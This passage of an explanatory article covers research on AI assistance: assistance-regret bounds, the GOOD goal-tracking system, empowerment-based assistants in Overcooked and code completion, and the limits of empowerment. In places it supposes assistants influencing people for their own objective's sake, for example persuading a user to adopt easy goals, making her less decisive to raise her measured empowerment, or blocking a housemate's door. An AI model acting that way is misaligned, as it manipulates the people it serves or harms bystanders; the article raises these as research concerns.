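$$R_T^\alpha = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^T r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^T r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

The first sum is the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, and the second is the total the two players actually earned. $\alpha$ is the fraction of the best total that they have to match.

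An algorithm can't try every pair of policies because their number, like that of the coordinator's rules, grows too quickly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues reduce the work by using diminishing returns. An assistant's policy lists one response for each thing the human might do, and the human picks the action whose response best serves her preference. Adding another useful response helps less if the list already serves most of the preferences she might have well.

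Their algorithms achieve $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. This number also arises in a simpler problem with diminishing returns. Suppose an algorithm adds $k$ items to a list, and each item closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap to the best list. At most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the gap then remains, which is 35% for ten items and approaches $1/e$, or 37%, as $k$ grows. Assistance games need a more elaborate method, which guarantees the same fraction.

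In the long run, if the best pair of policies would earn 0.9 per round, the two players will average at least about 0.57. Over $T$ rounds, their total can fall short of this guarantee by an amount that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the shortfall per round shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the human signal which policy the assistant should use, the total shortfall grows only as $T^{1/2}$, and halving the shortfall per round takes four times as many rounds.

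They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction than $1 - 1/e$ in every such game unless RP = NP. That would mean a randomised algorithm can quickly find a solution whenever a computer can quickly check one, which few computer scientists believe. The limit holds even if a single planner chooses both players' policies, so poor communication alone doesn't explain it. But it applies to the hardest games, and an assistant may do much better when the possible goals, such as houses, have a regular structure.

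The guarantee also requires the human to follow an algorithm. She has to work out what a joint planner would choose and change her own policy only rarely, so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant learns a separate response to each of her actions. The guarantee might not hold for someone who often changes what her signals mean.

This assumes that the person's preferences may change over time, but not in response to earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces basic limits without this assumption. For example, the assumption would fail if a robot made its owner want dinner by frying onions.

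### Goals that nobody listed in advance

Both AssistanceZero and these algorithms need a set of possible goals in advance, even if the set is enormous. But a person talking to a chatbot may want something no designer thought of, or may work out what she wants only during the conversation. Ma and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for cake ingredients, then says she wants a vanilla cake for 12, and adds "no dairy" only after the assistant asks a question.

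An *open-universe assistance game* replaces the single hidden $\theta$ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during the conversation. The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies.

Exact inference in such a game is intractable, so Ma and colleagues approximate it with a system called GOOD. A language model proposes sets of goals that fit the conversation and removes those that no longer do. It then compares the remaining sets in pairs, judging which of the two is more likely. Each win adds two to a set's $\alpha$, each loss adds two to its $\beta$, and each tie adds one to both. After three wins and one loss, a set has $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 2$, for an average of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta) = 0.75$. This $\alpha$ is not the one in assistance regret.

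GOOD acts on sets that have a high average and a low variance, with the variance calculated from a Beta distribution. It also passes the sets that don't meet these criteria to the language model, which can then discuss them with the user.

However, the variance falls as the model makes more comparisons, so GOOD can become more confident even if the user has said nothing new. With six wins and two losses, the average is still 0.75 but the variance is about half as large.

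Ma and colleagues tested GOOD with simulated users on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding. They report that it matched the users' wishes better than systems that didn't track goals explicitly did. Language models did most of the judging, and the researchers checked their judgments against human ratings. They don't claim that GOOD is optimal or always settles on the right goals.

Letting goals change also brings back the problem of influence, since an agent could gain by persuading the user to adopt lots of easy goals.

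### Helping without inferring a reward

A different approach avoids inferring what the person wants and tries to increase her influence over what happens, which researchers call *empowerment*. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures it by how much the person's current action reveals about the future:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

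Here $s^+$ is a randomly chosen future state, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much, on average, knowing the person's action $a_t^H$ reduces uncertainty about that state.

Suppose a person chooses each of two doors half the time. If each door reliably leads to a different room, her choice gives one bit of information about where she will be. If she ends up in the wrong room 10% of the time, it gives 0.53 bits. If boxes block both doors, her choice gives no information, so an assistant can increase her empowerment by moving the boxes.

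An assistant with this objective is a fixed-reward agent. It watches the person to find out how much effect her actions have, and nothing she does changes its goal. It also doesn't have to separate her preferences from her mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed is impossible from behaviour alone.

The paper proves a link between empowerment and reward for a noisily rational person. If the person can reach every state, her possible reward functions are spread evenly over the states, and the agent looks far enough ahead, then

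$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \leq \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where $J$ is her average reward over all those possible reward functions. High empowerment therefore guarantees a certain average reward. But one particular person may still do badly, because she has only one of those reward functions.

The researchers tested the method with a simulated cook in *Overcooked*, a game in which players prepare food together:

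| Kitchen layout | New empowerment method | Inferring the reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in all three layouts. But the assistant that inferred the reward did worse than random actions in the cramped room, so it was a weak baseline, and the results don't show that inferring rewards is a bad approach in general. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the empowerment assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. This increased the effect of the cook's choice, but filling the other pot might have produced a meal sooner.

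### Stopping where the programmer has a choice

Ellis and colleagues applied the same idea to an assistant that suggests computer code. Programmers write a lot of routine, predictable code and then reach a point where they have to make a decision. The assistant should write the routine code and stop at that point.

To train it, the researchers took code written by people and cut it off at a random point. A language model $\hat{\pi}$ then estimated how predictable the next pieces of text, or tokens, were. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation that met the condition

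$$-\log \hat{\pi}(\text{continuation} \mid \text{code so far}) < \eta$$

Suppose $\eta$ corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of 0.77, while all four have a probability of 0.31. The assistant therefore learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. When a language model simulated the programmer, the method raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained by ordinary fine-tuning.

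Predicting what the programmer will write next requires some guess about what she is doing, although this method doesn't name her goal. A similar assistant in the Minecraft experiment, which acted only when it could confidently predict what the builder would do, built just 2.3% of the house. The approach may work better for code because so much code is routine. But predictable code can be wrong, so an assistant trained this way may confidently complete a common mistake.

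### When more influence is not what she wants

A reward-learning agent can settle on the wrong preferences. An empowerment agent can't make that mistake, but it also can't tell which kinds of influence a person values. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple deciding to have a child. Having a child will limit where they can go on holiday, so an agent trying to keep their options open might get in their way. An agent that had learned their preferences would rank having the child above those choices.

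The measure also depends on what the person does. If she always takes the left-hand door because she likes the room behind it, her choice carries no information, and her measured empowerment is zero even if both doors are open. If she chose by flipping a coin, she would score a full bit, so an agent could raise her score by making her less decisive.

Mutual information also doesn't depend on which outcome follows which action. If the kitchen robot shreds the papers whenever the owner says "keep" and keeps them whenever she says "shred", her words determine what happens just as completely as they would with an obedient robot. A noisily rational owner, as in the theorem, would learn to say the opposite of what she meant, but she might lose some papers while learning this.

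The agent's designers also have to decide whose influence counts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies an assistant that empowers its user in a space shared with a bystander. If the assistant controls a bottleneck, such as the only passage between two rooms, it may help the user at the bystander's expense so often that the bystander loses influence overall. For example, if the kitchen robot clears the owner's way by piling boxes against her housemate's door, it increases the owner's empowerment and reduces the housemate's.

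An assistance game with one human doesn't count the housemate's preferences separately either. But if the owner cares about her housemate, the robot can learn that the owner wouldn't want the door blocked, whereas a robot that maximises only the owner's influence can't take that into account.
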